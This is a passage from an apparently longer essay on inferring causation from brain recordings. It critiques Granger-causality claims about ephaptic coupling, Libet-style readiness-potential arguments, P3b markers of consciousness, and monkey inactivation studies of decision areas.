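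Unlike any neuron, a classifier receives every electrode's output at once, along with hundreds of trials that the researchers have labelled with the right answer. It can also use signals that the brain almost certainly doesn't. For example, classifiers can tell from blood oxygenation whether someone is looking at a face or a house, but few people would conclude that the visual system uses blood oxygenation to recognise faces.

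Nor does it help to show that one signal decodes better than another. Suppose researchers calculate a field *E* from neural activity *V*, and *M* is the remembered item. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

*I*(*M*; *E*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *V*),

where *I* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The calculation can lose information about the memory but can't add any. A classifier may still do better with *E*. If two electrodes pick up the same large background fluctuation and differ slightly according to the memory, subtracting one from the other makes the difference easy to find, although subtraction only throws information away. An electric field is the slope of the voltage in space, so calculating one involves just this kind of subtraction.

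Decoding is more useful on trials where the animal makes a mistake. If the decoded location matches where the animal looked rather than where the target had been, the signal is tied more closely to the choice than to the stimulus. This counts against the signal merely reflecting what the eyes received, but it is consistent with both a signal that causes the choice and one that results from it.

### Granger causality

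Granger causality brings in the order of events. A researcher first predicts a signal *B* from its own past, then adds the past of another signal *A*:

*B*ₜ = Σₖ *a*ₖ*B*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*ₜ

*B*ₜ = Σₖ *b*ₖ*B*ₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ *c*ₖ*A*ₜ₋ₖ + *e*′ₜ

The errors *e* and *e*′ are what each equation fails to predict, and the strength of the influence from *A* to *B* is

*F*(*A*→*B*) = ln [var(*e*) / var(*e*′)].

A strength of zero means that *A* adds nothing. If *A* halves the variance of the error, the strength is about 0.69. For spikes, *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models of Ensemble Neural Spiking Activity* uses likelihoods instead of variances. It measures how much less probable a neuron's recorded spikes become when the model leaves out another neuron's activity.

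The test would be good evidence of causation if the researcher had measured every common cause and measured all the signals equally well. Brain recordings rarely come close to meeting these conditions. If an unrecorded region sends input that reaches *A* after 10 milliseconds and *B* after 30 milliseconds, *A*'s past predicts *B* even though neither affects the other.

Unequal noise can be worse, because it can reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose that neural activity *x* has a variance of 1 and keeps 90% of its value from one moment to the next, plus a random change. The activity produces a field, which affects nothing. One instrument records the field perfectly, as *A* = *x*, and another records the activity with added noise of variance 1, as *B* = *x* + noise. Predicting *B* from its own past leaves an error variance of about 1.44, because that past is noisy. Adding the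 past of *A* reduces this to 1.19, for a Granger strength of about 0.19 from *A* to *B*. The strength from *B* to *A* is exactly zero, because the past of *A* already contains everything useful that the past of *B* could add. The test therefore wrongly indicates that the field influences the activity.

Smoothing causes a similar problem. A filter that averages samples from before and after each moment mixes some later data into every value, so the filtered signal can start to change before the event that caused the change. All these problems are more likely when a researcher calculates one variable from the other, because the calculation can make one of them smoother or less noisy.

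### Pinotsis and Miller's case for the electric field

Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller have used decoding and Granger causality to argue that the brain's electric field guides neurons as well as reflecting their activity. Their studies rely on recordings from two macaques performing a delayed-saccade task. A target appeared at one of six positions around a screen and vanished. The monkey had to remember the position for 750 milliseconds and then look there to earn a drop of water. Each implanted array had 32 electrodes, 0.4 millimetres apart, in a region of the frontal cortex such as the frontal or supplementary eye fields, which help control eye movements.

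The neurons that are active while an animal holds a memory change from trial to trial, so it is unclear what keeps the memory stable. In *Beyond dimension reduction*, Pinotsis and Miller (2022) proposed that the electric field does, since many different arrangements of active neurons can produce the same field.

They calculated the electric field from the local field potential (LFP) rather than recording it separately from the neural activity. First they fitted a model in which each electrode samples a local population of neurons, and the populations influence one another along a line. The model estimates the average voltage across the cells' membranes, and it explained about 40% of the variance in the recordings. Then they treated the patch of cortex as a cylindrical fibre of parallel neurons with synchronous input, calculated the voltage just outside it, and derived the field from the slope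 of that voltage. For some analyses they used the LFP itself in place of the modelled membrane voltage.

The calculated fields were more similar across trials with the same target than the neural activity was. They also differed between targets, and classifiers identified the remembered position better from the fields than from the activity. Pinotsis and Miller suggested that the field acts as "guard rails" for the changing activity of neurons. But a sum over many sources is usually steadier than its parts, whether or not it influences them. The average of a hundred independent values varies only a tenth as much as each value does. The fields were calculated from the voltages, so they can't contain more information about the target than the voltages did. The two classifiers, naïve Bayes and diagonal linear discriminant analysis, also ignore correlations between their inputs, so a calculation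 that removes shared fluctuations is likely to help them. When the study came out, Trafton reported in *Neurons Are Fickle. Electric Fields Are More Reliable for Information* that Pinotsis described the direction of influence as the next question.

Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, took up that question with recordings from both eye fields. They compared two versions of their model:

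d*V*ₘ/d*t* = −*V*ₘ/*τ* + *K* ∗ *f*(*V*ₘ) + *U*

d*V*ₘ/d*t* = −*V*ₘ/*τ* + *K* ∗ *f*(*V*ₘ + *V*ₑ) + *U*

Here *V*ₘ is the membrane voltage, *K* the strength of the connections between sites, *f* a function that turns voltage into firing, and *U* outside input. The second version adds the voltage outside the cells, *V*ₑ, to represent ephaptic coupling. This version fitted better for four of the six target positions in the frontal eye fields, but for only two of six in the supplementary eye fields.

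They considered two explanations for the failures. Either there was no ephaptic coupling at those positions, or the second model had overfitted, since it predicted changes in activity of up to 200% in one region and 600% in the other. They chose overfitting because their Granger analysis found an influence at every position. The mixed result of the model comparison therefore gives the Granger analysis little independent support. Even a clearly better fit would have been ambiguous, because *V*ₑ is a smoothed version of the activity and could improve the fit by compensating for connections that the model lacks.

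### Whether the Granger result shows that the field leads

Pinotsis and Miller ran their Granger analysis across space instead of time, because electric fields spread at close to the speed of light and so, they reasoned, a field has no useful past. At each moment they moved along the line of electrodes and tested whether the field at the sites already passed helped to predict activity at the next site, then tested the reverse. For one target position in the frontal eye fields, the strength was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 from activity to field. The examples they gave from both regions showed the same pattern throughout the delay, with values of about 6.4 to 8.2 from field to activity and 0.01 to 0.08 from activity to field. They concluded that the field drives the activity.

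Neural activity certainly produces the field, and in this study the researchers calculated the field from the activity, so the activity completely determined it. Yet the test scored this influence at only 0.04. That low score is the best reason to doubt the high score the test gave to the disputed influence.

Such a result could arise even if the field affected nothing. Suppose the activity *V* at each electrode is an independent random number, and the "field" *F* is the average of the activity there and at the two neighbouring electrodes. The activity at electrode 11 can then be calculated exactly from the field at electrode 10 and the activity at electrodes 9 and 10, because 3*F*₁₀ = *V*₉ + *V*₁₀ + *V*₁₁. The Granger strength from field to activity is therefore infinite. In the other direction, on a long enough row, it is close to zero, because the field's values at earlier electrodes predict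 its next value almost as well without the activity as with it. Pinotsis and Miller's formula for the field is more complicated but also combines activity from both sides of each point, so the field at the sites already passed contains some of the activity at the sites ahead. How much this contributed to their result depends on how widely the formula spreads each site's activity.

The size of the effect also suggests a mathematical link between the two variables. If the reported strengths are logarithms of the kind defined above, as the methods section indicates, a value of 7.83 means that adding the field cut the unpredicted variance roughly 2,500-fold. Such a large reduction is rare between two noisy biological processes but can easily occur when one variable is calculated from the other by a fixed formula.

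For this analysis they also took the activity from the version of the model without ephaptic coupling, reasonably trying to avoid assuming what they wanted to prove. But this means that in the equations behind both sets of numbers, activity produces the field and the field has no effect on activity. A real influence of the field on activity might have affected the recordings to which they fitted the model, but the test could not distinguish this from the effects of the calculation.

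The argument for replacing time with space is also doubtful. Although a field reaches a neuron almost instantly, the membrane takes milliseconds to charge. In Pinotsis and Miller's own equation for ephaptic coupling, the outside voltage alters the rate at which the membrane voltage changes, so its effect should build up over time, and researchers could look for it with an ordinary Granger analysis. Pinotsis and Miller compare their method to prospecting, in which geophysicists use measurements of gravity to find minerals underground. The comparison is apt, but it counts against their argument, because the gravitational field helps to predict where the ore is but did not cause it to be there.

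Pinotsis and Miller also make a theoretical argument based on synergetics, the physicist Hermann Haken's theory of how systems organise themselves. In such systems, slow variables govern fast ones, as the temperature of a heated fluid governs the patterns its molecules form. They argue that the field is slow, partly because physicists treat the brain's fields as "quasi-static". That term normally means that the field at each instant follows from the currents at that instant. If so, the field changes as quickly as the currents do, not more slowly.

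### Circular causality and cytoelectric coupling

Their broader idea, which they call circular causality, is the loop already described, in which neurons produce a field that then acts on them. It is more plausible than the Granger result, and it has some support from experiments in which neurons in brain slices respond to electric fields. In Pinotsis and Miller's data, activity tended to fluctuate more when the field in one region predicted the field in the other, as one would expect from a loop. But larger fluctuations also produce larger fields, so the same pattern could appear without feedback. Even if there is a loop, the ratio of two predictive strengths doesn't show how much activity would change without the field.

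Pinotsis and Miller (2026), in *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity*, extend the argument to single trials, using LFPs from the prefrontal cortex during the same kind of task. They again calculated the field from the activity, and the influence from field to neurons again came out stronger than the reverse. Coupling strength also rose and fell with the power of the LFP's oscillations from trial to trial, and they conclude that the field accounts for some of the variability in neural activity. But both quantities come from the same recordings. In their 2023 paper, they noted that an ordinary Granger analysis tends to give larger values when activity increases, because the signal stands out better from the noise. Unless something rules out this effect, a link between coupling strength and power is weak evidence that one explains the other.

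The researchers present the result as support for the cytoelectric coupling hypothesis. MIT News' *Electric fields help guide neural activity, even from moment to moment* describes the proposed mechanism, in which electric fields alter the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside neurons, in a way that tunes the cells to oscillate together. The hypothesis predicts that fields help form the groups of neurons that hold a memory. LFPs can't show whether the scaffolding changed, and neurons could also form such groups by strengthening their synapses. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to alter the field around cells while keeping their synaptic input the same, then look for structural changes.

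In the Granger analysis, a stronger influence from activity to field would have counted against Pinotsis and Miller, but their way of calculating the field made that result unlikely whatever the brain was doing. A fairer check would be to run the whole analysis on simulated recordings from a network in which fields have no effect. If the strengths again came out near 8 and 0.04, the original figures would be no evidence of ephaptic coupling. Another check would be to replace the field with a smoothed version of the activity that has no electrical meaning, and see whether it predicts just as well.

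New recordings could more strictly test Pinotsis and Miller's idea that the field influences when neurons fire. Researchers could measure the field with one set of electrodes and the spikes of nearby cells with another, then check whether the field improves predictions of when a cell will fire, after accounting for the other recorded spikes. A precise estimate close to zero would count against a strong influence, unless an opposing influence happened to cancel it. An improvement would support the idea, but unrecorded neurons that drive both the field and the cell could also produce it. Ruling out that explanation would require an experiment that changes the field.

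## EEG signals that come before or after the mental event

Granger causality relies on the order of events, and so does a simpler argument that has shaped how people interpret two EEG waves. The readiness potential starts before people report wanting to move, so many researchers took it for an earlier, unconscious decision. The P3b appears about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, typically only when people notice the stimulus, so it became a leading candidate marker of conscious perception.

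### Libet's clock

The readiness potential is a slow negative drift in voltage at the top of the head before a self-paced movement. Kornhuber and Deecke discovered it in 1965. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the noise in a single recording is about ten times stronger than the signal, so researchers usually align more than 30 recordings to the moment of movement and average them.

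*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) tested whether the conscious wish to move begins as early as the drift. Students watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After the first circuit, they flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. Each series had 40 movements, and five students provided most of the data.

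The students placed their wish to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The readiness potential began about 535 milliseconds before muscle activity in most series where they said every movement had been spontaneous, and about a second before it in series that included some planning. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision.

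The students' clock readings were slightly off. They placed their awareness of *actually moving* at 86 milliseconds before the muscle was active, and a weak pulse to the skin about 50 milliseconds too early. But these errors are too small to account for a gap of about 350 milliseconds.

The measured times are more secure than the conclusions drawn from them. If the wish came after the drift began, it can't have started the drift. But the drift could still have caused the wish and the wish caused the movement, or some third process could have caused all of them. Libet's conclusion also assumes that the start of the drift is a decision. Schurger, Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that people can cancel a self-initiated movement until about 200 milliseconds beforehand, so whatever happens half a second before a movement doesn't commit the person to making it.

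Averaging across trials can also hide differences in when the activity begins. If activity starts to rise one second before half of the movements and 0.2 seconds before the rest, the average starts to rise one second before movement, which is wrong for half of the trials. Libet and colleagues had only the averages, so they could not compare the timing of the drift and the wish for each movement.

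### Random drift to a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered an explanation of the drift in which nothing is decided when it starts. They assume that activity in the motor system, *x*, changes in small steps and that a movement follows when *x* reaches a threshold:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

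*I* is a constant push towards moving, present because the experimenter expects a movement before long. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* back down. *ξ* is random noise and *c* sets its size. With time in seconds, they used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298.

Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k* = 0.22 and never reach the threshold. Without a threshold, noise would spread *x* around that level with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above the level, so an ordinary fluctuation is enough to cross it. Fluctuations also fade slowly, losing roughly two-thirds of their size in about two seconds (1/*k*). *x* has therefore usually been climbing for a while when it reaches the threshold, and aligning many trials at the crossing and averaging them produces a smooth ramp before it.

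The ramp in a readiness potential depends on which stretches of activity are averaged. Someone who averaged a river's level over the days before each flood would see a steady rise, but would miss the times when the river rose almost as far and then fell. In the same way, the readiness potential averages only the fluctuations that ended in a movement.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 people from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (*r*² = 0.96). They didn't tune these values to the EEG, which strengthens the evidence, and nearby values fitted less well. Still, many models can produce a smooth curve that steepens towards the end, so a high *r*² only modestly supports this one.

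They also tested a new prediction. If activity is always drifting, people should respond faster to a click that happens to arrive when activity is near the threshold. In a second task, a click sometimes interrupted the wait, and people had to press the button as fast as they could. In 13 people, the EEG was more negative during the half-second before the click in the fastest third of trials than in the slowest third. People couldn't have been preparing for the click, because its timing was unpredictable, and the researchers excluded the 4% of trials on which people said they had been about to move anyway. Fast responses also weren't concentrated late in the wait, as they would have been if readiness had simply built up over time.

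In the model, the activity behind the readiness potential affects when the movement happens, so it isn't just a side-effect. If an experimenter could raise *x* at a random moment, the simulated person would move sooner. Schurger and colleagues call this causal role "incidental" because they think the activity isn't directed at producing a movement. The smooth ramp exists only in the average, and its start doesn't mark an event in the brain. On their account, the decision happens when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press, which is close to when people say they felt the urge.

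Schurger and colleagues wrote that their study showed only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity. If it does, Libet's times are no longer evidence of an early unconscious decision. Such a decision could still occur, but showing that it does would require other evidence.

### Is there preparation in the signal after all?

The model assumes random fluctuations that nobody has yet measured directly. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) makes this point and shows that a model without them does about as well. In this alternative, each trial begins with a random starting level and a random slope, and activity then climbs in a straight line to the threshold. The time of the movement is fixed from the start of the trial, yet the model produces realistic waiting times and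 a good readiness potential. It also predicts faster responses to a click when activity is closer to the threshold, so the interruption experiment doesn't distinguish between the two models.

Bogler and colleagues also object that summaries of the 2012 model overstate the noise's role. Up to the threshold crossing, the constant push contributes an average of 0.7 units of input, and the noise contributes an average of zero. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person rattling it. But noise that is equally likely to push up or down averages zero however much it matters. In the 2012 model, removing the noise prevents the movement, and removing the push delays it implausibly long. Both cause the movement, but only the noise explains why some waits are longer than others.

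Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found a pattern that the original accumulator model doesn't explain. People waiting for a target could skip ahead when they chose to in some blocks, and had to skip when told to in others. Their EEG varied less from trial to trial as either kind of skip approached, but the drop was larger before the skips they chose. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise shrank as the action approached, which suggests that some consistent process precedes a self-initiated action.

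A better test of whether the early drift predicts movement includes stretches of recording that don't end in movement. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues showed people landscape pictures. On some trials people pressed a key to move on, and on others the picture changed by itself after a similar delay. Classifiers separated the two kinds of trial very well from about 100 milliseconds before the change, but not reliably any earlier. When the researchers used the method of previous studies, comparing activity just before a movement with activity earlier in the same trial, movement seemed predictable much sooner. Their simulations showed that slowly varying noise can make movement seem predictable earlier than it is.

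Reviewers of Jeay-Bizot and colleagues' study objected that finding no early differences in 15 people doesn't show that there are none, especially since performance before the last 100 milliseconds looked slightly better than chance. They also pointed out that an early difference wouldn't have refuted the drift model, in which activity also rises before the decision. The study is good evidence that a visible ramp can be a poor predictor, but weaker evidence about when the decision occurs.

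Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the readiness potential is related to people's reports of preparing to move. In some, a sound interrupted people at random and they said whether they had already been preparing. The readiness potential seemed to be present mainly when they said yes. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, repeated this but told people to cancel the movement when they heard the sound. Some presses came within 200 milliseconds, too soon for people to have stopped them. Without these trials, the early readiness potential in the remaining data from 20 people was unrelated to whether they reported preparing. Including them among the "preparing" trials made a readiness potential reappear, which may explain the earlier findings.

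*Tuning into the brain* (2025) suggests that people asked about an intention may draw on the activity behind the readiness potential to answer. That activity could therefore help cause the report without causing the intention or the action. If so, asking people to watch for an urge partly creates the correlation that Libet set out to measure.

Other researchers still think the signal reflects preparation, because it varies with what people are about to do. *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* reports that in 28 people bending an elbow, the potential grew as the load increased and shrank when the movement was to take longer. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, varied how well people could predict the result of a button press and concluded that the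 signal reflects that prediction. Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, recorded 25 people solving the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. The negative drift was more sustained before moves people had worked out themselves than before instructed ones, and the difference was largest at the first move of a sequence, when most of the planning takes place.

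Random drift alone doesn't explain why a heavier load should give a larger potential. Some of the signal probably reflects preparation, at least near the movement, when the motor cortex is sending its commands. But this doesn't support Libet's conclusion, since a person can be prepared for a movement before deciding to make it. It also doesn't show that the preparation contributes to the movement, because these experiments changed the task and not the build-up.

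Brain damage comes closer to changing the build-up. Schurger, Hu and colleagues note that the readiness potential is weak or absent in people with lesions of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. They can still move voluntarily, though often clumsily, so voluntary movement doesn't require a normal readiness potential at the scalp. But the activity that normally produces the potential might still occur in a form that the electrodes don't detect.

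### The P3b and what surrounds a perception

To look for the basis of conscious perception, researchers often show a stimulus so faint or brief that people notice it only about half the time, then compare the EEG on seen and unseen trials. The P3b, a broad positive wave, was often one of the clearest differences. Supporters of the global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, a co-author of the drift model, helped to develop, took it to be a sign of "ignition", in which activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself across much of the brain, including the prefrontal cortex. On this theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when ignition occurs.

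Jaan Aru and colleagues argued in 2012 that comparing seen with unseen trials mixes up the prerequisites, substrate and consequences of an experience. Prerequisites, such as being alert or paying attention at the right moment, come before the experience. The substrate is the activity that directly underlies it. Consequences, such as keeping the stimulus in memory or choosing a response, follow from it. All three are more common on seen trials, so they all show up in the comparison. Aru and Bachmann (2015), in *Still wanted—the mechanisms of consciousness!*, blamed this problem for much of the lack of progress in finding the basis of experience.

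A consequence of perception isn't necessarily a side-effect. The process behind the P3b might be essential for remembering a stimulus or pressing the right button, even if it contributes nothing to seeing the stimulus. The dispute is only about whether the process helps to produce the perception.

In "no-report" experiments, researchers try to remove the consequences by showing people something they don't have to respond to. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes a three-phase design used by Michael Pitts and colleagues. In the first phase, people did a distracting task while an unexpected shape appeared, and at least half of them failed to notice it. The researchers then asked about the shape, so in the second phase people noticed it while still doing the distracting task. In the third phase, the task was about the shape itself.

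The P3b appeared in the third phase, when people's task involved the shape, but not in the second, when they first became aware of it. If the P3b were part of seeing the shape, it should have appeared in the second phase. Gamma activity, which earlier studies had also linked to consciousness, followed the same pattern.

Pitts and colleagues then varied both visibility and relevance, in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*. People responded to only one of two types of stimulus. The relevant type produced a strong P3b when people saw it, but the irrelevant type produced none, even though people later said they had seen it. An earlier negative wave, the visual awareness negativity, differed between seen and unseen stimuli of both types. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues used visual masks to hide pictures of animals and objects on some trials but not others. Visible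 pictures produced a large P3b when people had to report them and none when they didn't.

The main objection is to the evidence that people saw the irrelevant stimuli. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* points out that in the experiment with two types of stimulus, people answered a questionnaire only after a block of 600 trials, so they had to recall things that hadn't mattered to them, on average from more than five minutes earlier. They might have seen some of the irrelevant stimuli and assumed that they had seen the rest. This could explain a smaller P3b, but a missing P3b is hard to explain this way when people saw a good share of the stimuli.

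Later experiments tried to avoid relying on memory. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* describes a method that uses pupil changes and eye movements to judge, trial by trial, whether someone has seen a faint face. This method instead assumes that the eyes react to a seen face in the same way whether or not the person has to report it. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* calls the earlier no-report results inconclusive, but its modified experiments also found that the P3b didn't vary with how strongly people perceived the stimuli.

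No-report designs separate experience from overt responses, such as button presses, but not from judgements that people make privately, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the skull. For example, someone may see a face and silently think "there's the face again". Activity that survives in a no-report experiment could therefore still be a consequence of perception. The P3b didn't survive, so this objection doesn't restore its link with seeing.

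These results are stronger evidence against the P3b than the drift model is against the readiness potential. If people see a stimulus without the process that produces the P3b, that process isn't necessary for seeing. But a missing P3b doesn't prove that the process is absent, because a weaker or more local version of the same activity might not be detectable at the scalp. Recordings alone can't show whether that activity would contribute anything.

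### The Cogitate experiments

Recordings from inside the skull can fill part of that gap. The Cogitate consortium, an "adversarial collaboration", brought together supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network constrain one another. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the predictions the two sides agreed on in advance.

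*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reported results from 256 participants, who looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time during fMRI, MEG or recordings from electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, since the content of consciousness changes both times. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was in view.

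The results did not fully support either prediction. The prefrontal cortex responded when images appeared, but the researchers found no general ignition when the images vanished. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor sensitivity can't explain this, because other areas responded clearly when the image vanished and the same prefrontal sites had responded when it appeared. Areas at the back of the cortex stayed active while the image was in view, as integrated information theory predicts, but they did not stay synchronised. Ferrante and colleagues also found synchronisation between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were seeing, which fits the workspace theory better.

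The missing burst counts against the idea that every change in what people see requires a new prefrontal ignition. A workspace theorist could reply that people didn't consciously register the disappearance as an event, because it was irrelevant to their task. The same uncertainty about irrelevant stimuli affects the P3b experiments.

The prefrontal activity that did occur is also ambiguous. A response when an image appears could be part of seeing it or a result of having seen it. Every image was easy to see, so the experiment didn't compare seen with unseen images. It also didn't test whether altering the prefrontal activity would change perception.

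## Silencing and driving neurons

To find out whether activity in a brain region contributes to a perception or a choice, researchers have to change that activity. They usually silence some neurons to test whether behaviour depends on them, or make them fire to test whether extra firing can shift behaviour. Neither method changes a rhythm or a field alone, because a drug that stops a patch of cortex from firing also changes the rhythms and fields that those cells produce. These methods are therefore better at showing which cells matter than which property of their activity matters, and even the results about cells have been hard to interpret.

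### What each method sets and what else it disturbs

The oldest method is the lesion, which destroys tissue permanently. Cutting or suction can also sever axons that merely pass through the region. According to *A robust role for motor cortex*, this problem led researchers to use toxins such as ibotenic acid, which kill cell bodies and are meant to leave passing axons intact. Even a lesion confined to its target affects other regions. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) note in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that after the loss of the primary auditory cortex, the part of the thalamus that supplies its input degenerates.

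Inactivation silences neurons reversibly. The most common drug for this is muscimol, which mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA and stops cell bodies from firing but spares passing axons. Cooling the tissue also reduces firing. In chemogenetics, a virus or a genetic modification gives neurons an artificial receptor, and a drug that activates the receptor quiets them. Optogenetics uses the same methods to give neurons light-sensitive proteins, so that light silences or drives them. Microstimulation passes a small current through an electrode to make nearby cells fire.

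| Method | Effect on the target | Speed | What else it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Destroys cells | Permanent | Passing axons, blood supply, connected regions |
| Muscimol | Stops firing | Starts within minutes, lasts hours | Neighbouring tissue that the drug reaches |
| Cooling | Reduces firing | Minutes | Tissue supplied by cooled blood vessels |
| Chemogenetics | Quiets chosen cells | Minutes to hours | Other receptors that the drug activates |
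| Optogenetics | Silences or drives chosen cells | Milliseconds | Tissue that the light heats, cells that respond to light |
| Microstimulation | Makes cells and axons fire | Milliseconds | Distant cells whose axons run near the electrode |

Optogenetics is the most precise of these methods, but it can have unwanted effects. *Overcoming off-target optical stimulation-evoked cortical activity in the mouse brain in vivo* reports that light from the optical fibre itself evoked strong activity in the visual cortex of mice. Neurons also react to changes in their neighbours, so silencing some can alter the activity of others. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment that suppressed one type of inhibitory cell in the middle layer of the cortex, after which cells of the same type in other layers became more active. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021)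 reports that suppressing a small patch of cortex had mixed effects on the surrounding network.

*Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity based on spontaneous circuit dynamics* lists experiments in which microstimulation changed the direction of motion that an animal perceived, or biased it towards classifying objects as faces. But the current also excites axons, and the resulting spikes can travel backwards to cells in other regions. Those cells may then change the animal's choice by a route that bypasses the target, which would violate Woodward's second condition.

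### Motion decisions in monkeys

A long-running dispute about silencing concerns how monkeys judge motion. The monkey watches a patch of moving elements, decides which way most of them drift, and reports its answer by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area, MT, respond to motion in particular directions. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, LIP, fire more and more while the monkey is deciding to look at the place they represent. Their firing rises faster when the motion is stronger, as expected if they were adding up evidence until there was enough for a decision.

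Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from both areas in two macaques and then silenced each area in turn. On each trial, the monkeys saw a patch of 19 small striped elements for 1.05 seconds, with some drifting together while the rest flickered. The researchers first measured how closely each neuron's firing tracked the monkey's choice. Given a neuron's spike counts from two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices, the "choice probability" is the chance of correctly telling which trial was which. Guessing would give 0.5. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70, so on correlation alone LIP looked much more involved in the decision.

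They then injected between 40 and 80 micrograms of muscimol (56 on average), which was at the top of the range that earlier studies had used. Electrodes a millimetre from the injection confirmed that the neurons had fallen silent, and the researchers estimated that the silenced region reached at least 2.5 millimetres in every direction. To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted the choices with

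*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*x* − *α*)))

where *P* is the probability of choosing one particular target and *x* is the strength of the motion towards it. The bias *α* shifts the curve sideways, and the sensitivity *β* is its slope.

Silencing MT in six sessions cut sensitivity by 68.5%. For an unbiased monkey, a cut of this size would, for example, lower accuracy from 88% to about 65% at the same strength of motion. In three of the sessions, performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells don't cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy.

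Silencing LIP in 21 sessions cut sensitivity by only 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and hardly changed the bias. Judging from the test statistic, the margin of error was about five or six percentage points either way, so a loss of much more than 10% is unlikely. The monkeys also gave early and late motion the same relative weight as before, which suggests that they hadn't changed how they used the evidence. The drug did affect a control task in which the monkeys could look towards either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often, and their eyes landed less accurately there.

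Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals don't seem critical for the decision and may come from feedback or long training. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) had already reported a similar result in rats in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*. Silencing the posterior parietal cortex had little effect on the rats' decisions about sounds, although its neurons track the accumulating evidence. Silencing a frontal area with similar signals had a much larger effect.

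A choice signal that comes from feedback might persist in the local field potential (LFP) when the local cells stop firing, because input from other regions still arrives. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) uses this idea to separate choice signals by source. The researchers recorded LFPs in visual area MT while two monkeys judged motion, and in visual area V4 while two others judged shapes. They compared how well the LFPs predicted choices before and after silencing the local spikes, and found that different frequency bands reflect different sources, so a single LFP can mix signals that depend on local spikes with signals that arrive from elsewhere.

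### Deficits that fade

In Katz and colleagues' main experiments, the silenced LIP cells represented the location of a target, not of the moving patch. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet tried silencing the cells that represented the patch's location instead. Yang Zhou and David Freedman of the University of Chicago compared the two arrangements in 2019. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions also plays crucial role in decision making*, silencing the posterior parietal cortex, which includes LIP, impaired decisions in both arrangements, but more when the stimulus was in the affected part of the visual field than when the targets were.

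Zhou and Freedman concluded that LIP contributes more to evaluating what the animal sees than to planning where it will look. This fits the recordings in *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions and sensory modalities* (2025), in which LIP neurons reflected a monkey's decision about a stimulus even when it answered with its hand. But damage to the parietal cortex can make an animal neglect one side of space, and a monkey that neglects a stimulus will judge it badly whether or not LIP normally contributes to the judgment.

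In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier studies had silenced too little of LIP and overlooked the early trials. They mapped the LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back. Then they injected muscimol at four depths in one hemisphere. The total dose was typically 160 micrograms, nearly three times Katz and colleagues' average, and they estimated that it silenced about one and a half times as much cortex. Two monkeys judged motion, and two others judged which of two targets had appeared first. One of the second pair received chemogenetic silencing instead of muscimol.

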